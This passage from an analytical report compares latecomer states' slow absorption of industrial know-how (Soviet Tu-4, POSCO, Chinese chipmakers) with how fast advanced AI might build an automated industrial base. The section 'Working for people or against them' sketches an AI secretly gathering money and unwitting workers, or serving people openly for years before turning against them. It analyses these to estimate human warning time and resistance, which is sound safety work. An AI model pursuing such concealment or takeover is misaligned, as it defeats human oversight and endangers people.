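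The sociologist Harry Collins, who divided tacit knowledge into three kinds, and the computer scientist Simon Thorne raise a different objection in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (2026). They argue that language models learn from written text, while new expertise forms in conversation within small, closed groups of experts. Their example is an early type of gas laser. Scientists who built one from circuit diagrams naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench. This made the wire to the laser's top electrode too long, so its inductance (its resistance to sudden changes in current) was too high and the laser failed. Scientists in touch with a group that had a working laser mounted the capacitor upside down above the electrode, which kept the wire short. They could succeed without knowing why, and people explained the difference in terms of inductance only later.

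This argument is mainly about access, which a company could give to an AI it used. POSCO's trainees learned partly by attending the daily management meetings at Japanese steelworks, and a steelmaker could record such meetings for an AI. Collins and Thorne accept that speech input could make a difference. They doubt it would be enough, because people learn through a structured apprenticeship, and they worry that nobody could control what an AI picked up from so much talk.

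*What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) argues that language models can have tacit knowledge, but it defines the term as implicitly represented rules that affect a system's behaviour. A model could have tacit knowledge in this sense and still lack the practical knowledge needed to build a device, such as where to put a capacitor.

### From states to AI in four premises

The argument that advanced AI would be as slow as the states in this report needs four premises.

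1. An AI that has the written record but no practical experience starts where a latecomer state started.
2. The states' delays measure how long it takes to replace missing know-how.
3. An AI would replace that know-how in the same ways and at about the same speed.
4. An AI would have the other things that states had, such as land, workers and money.

If all four were true, an AI without teachers would need two to eight years to make its first working unit of most products, and perhaps 25 years to reach the frontier in the hardest industries.

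The first premise is unreliable in both directions. Even a poor state has people who can do manual work, whereas an AI needs robots. Second Thoughts' *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* notes that a human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors. Some companies have fitted thousands into a robot's fingertip, but the sensors fail under heavy use. The written record also has gaps because firms keep their recipes secret, including Samsung's 620-step process for making memory chips.

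But an AI need not start as a latecomer. If a leading chipmaker put one to work, the AI would have the company's recipes, machines and experienced staff from the first day, and it would be expanding an industry that already worked. As POSCO found at Pohang, expansion needs much less outside help than starting from nothing, though a large change of scale can bring new problems.

The second premise is mostly false. States spent some of the time on construction and on waiting for money, so the delays overstate how long they took to replace know-how. But the average delay leaves out failures, such as most attempts since 1970 to build a nuclear weapon, so it underestimates how long a new attempt should be expected to take.

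The third premise is the weakest. A state has to train each worker separately and loses a worker's knowledge when they leave, whereas an AI keeps its skills and its developer can copy them. CXMT's Korean engineers allegedly could not reconstruct Samsung's process from memory because each knew only part of it. If copies of an AI had worked on every step, they could combine what they had learned.

Lane's figures for South Korean factories, where a plant's material costs fell by about 5 percent with each doubling of its own accumulated output, give a rough idea of what such pooling could be worth. Suppose that 100 equal plants could share everything they learned. Each would then have the benefit of 100 times its own experience, which is 6.6 doublings, and its costs would be

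1 − 0.95^6.6 ≈ 29 percent

lower. This is close to an upper limit, because some of what a plant learns applies only to that plant. Yawata's furnace needed changes to suit Japanese coke, and experience with a hundred German furnaces would not have supplied them.

An AI would also read faster. Soviet-bloc programmers took years to adapt IBM's operating systems, and an AI that could already read and write code in many languages should do such work in a small fraction of the time. The time spent on trials would shrink less, because running more of them at once takes furnaces, wafers and engines that somebody has to pay for and build.

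### Working for people or against them

The fourth premise holds for an AI that works for a state or a large firm. Its employer owns land and factories, can hire people, and can order parts without hiding what they are for. The cases in this report apply most directly to such an AI. They also suggest that the delay depends heavily on how strongly the employer backs the project. Stalin's backing removed nearly all the institutional delay from the Tu-4, while China's engine makers spent years short of money.

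An AI acting against people would start with no territory, workforce or purchasing power of its own. It might steal or earn money and hire people who did not know whom they were working for, but it could not order 900 factories and institutes to cooperate, as Tupolev's sponsors did. Secrecy would slow it further, because buying equipment for many trials at once attracts attention. It would also struggle to find people willing to teach it if they knew what they were teaching.

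People who noticed such a project could also try to stop it. None of the civilian industries in this report faced a comparable threat. American export controls slowed China's chipmakers, but SMIC and CXMT kept their factories, staff and subsidies. Iraq's nuclear programme is a closer comparison. It lost a reactor to an air raid and still had no weapon a decade later, although it also lacked skilled people.

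A third possibility is that an AI works openly for people for years, helps them build automated factories, and then turns against them. Forethought points out that many routes to an AI takeover involve AI control of new physical infrastructure, so faster industrial growth would make a takeover possible sooner. An AI that first worked for people would have a state's resources until it turned, so the record of states would be a fair guide to how long the building would take, but not to how people would resist afterwards.

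### Two, five or fifteen years

The amount of warning people would get depends on how long it takes to go from AI that can do the thinking of engineers and managers to an industrial base that machines can run and expand without human workers.

AI systems might stop depending on human workers in two years, about as long as the Soviet Union took to fly its first Tu-4, a copy of the B-29. Others could easily miss much of that transition. Until August 1947, 25 months after Stalin's order, Western observers could take any Tu-4s they saw for the American B-29s interned in the Soviet Union. Most governments would not notice the transition until it was over, and they would have to respond with the laws, factories and agencies they already had. Even a government that acted on the first day could not open a new chip plant in time, because an American one takes about 38 months from permits to first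 wafers.

Institutions do not automatically speed up when technology does. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the example of a Covid vaccine in the United States, where the regulator held its key meeting almost a month after the trial results, possibly because it must give 15 days' public notice. Faster decisions can also be worse. Robert Kennedy wrote that if the Americans had been forced to decide within 24 hours during the Cuban missile crisis, they would have taken a different and riskier course.

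**Five years** would give a government time for one round of response, such as passing a law, setting up inspectors and building a few plants, but mistakes would be hard to correct before the five years ended. The European aviation authority expects to need three to six years to examine one Chinese airliner. The government would probably notice a build-out across a whole economy, which would show in electricity use and machinery orders, but it might miss a single secret project. China began recruiting foreign chip experts in 2019, and Reuters did not report the EUV machine until December 2025.

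For much of those five years, machines would still need people to do the physical work, as in Forethought's first stage. Those people could slow a project they distrusted by striking or refusing orders, or tell others about it. Binder calculates that if humans had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. Human labour would therefore be a weak limit on growth, but whoever did the last few tasks could still stop production. People would keep that power only if they understood they had it and could act together.

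The C919 took 15 years from launch to its first paying passengers. If AI-run industry took as long to develop, several governments in turn could test rules on small automated factories before large ones existed, and they would have little trouble detecting the build-up. But the AI would change over those 15 years, so a barrier measured against its first version might not hold against later ones. People might also come to depend on AI-run industry long before it could run without them, which would make it disruptive to switch off.

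The delay will not be equal everywhere, and the differences may matter as much as its length. If automated production doubles every D years, a country that gets there L years ahead of a rival will have

2^(L/D)

times as much of it. With a one-year doubling time, a two-year lead means four times the production, a figure Binder also gives. With a two-year doubling time, which Binder thinks more likely without fossil fuels, the same lead means only twice. Either would tempt a government to skip safety checks to shorten its own delay.

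Advanced AI might absorb know-how faster than human organisations have. Even people can beat the usual times when they are in a hurry, as Samsung did when it built a chip factory in six months. Machines could also work all 168 hours of the week, though that is at most twice the hours the Tu-4's builders worked at Kazan. An engine's endurance test would still take its full 150 hours, unless regulators came to accept a calculation instead.

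Advanced AI could also face longer delays than those in the human record. If robots remained clumsy, or if people stopped trusting AI after an accident, an AI could take longer to absorb industrial know-how than a state that started with a million willing workers.

### Known and new technology

Nearly all of these states were copying something that already worked. Tupolev knew that a bomber like the B-29 could fly, and Taiwan's engineers knew that RCA's chips could be made. An inventor does not have that assurance and may spend years on an idea that turns out to be impossible. The cases can suggest how fast AI might spread known ways of making steel, motors and chips, but they offer little evidence of how fast it could invent new ones.

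The few latecomers that went beyond copying usually did so after they had caught up. China put its Fuxing train into service 13 years after buying foreign trains, and Taiwan's TSMC took about 31 years from its founding to pull clearly ahead. By then, both had experienced staff and large orders. Collins and Thorne's account suggests why invention may be harder than copying for an AI trained on text. People have had decades to write down what they learned about a mature technology, but much of what they know at the frontier is still passed on in conversation. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI will speed up research most where reasoning or simulation is enough, and less where experiments are slow or expensive.

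Binder tries to avoid the problem by assuming no new technology and using American production methods from 2017. But the calculation still requires robots that can do the work people now do in American factories, and such robots do not yet exist. Binder thinks building them would be relatively straightforward because industrial arms have been strong and precise for over half a century. Many jobs may not need a good hand, since amputees farm with hooks that have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch.

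Second Thoughts is less confident. It says that no existing robot hand matches the human hand's combination of flexibility, sensitivity, strength and reliability, and that videos of robots can mislead because they may show one success out of a hundred attempts. If simple grippers and redesigned factories are enough, the build-out would mostly use known technology, and how fast states absorbed foreign know-how is relevant to its speed. If factories need hands nearly as good as ours, someone has to invent them first, and we can't estimate from these cases how long that would take. We also can't use them to estimate the timing of Forethought's third stage, in which machines too small to see build almost anything, because no country has ever had such an industry for others to copy.
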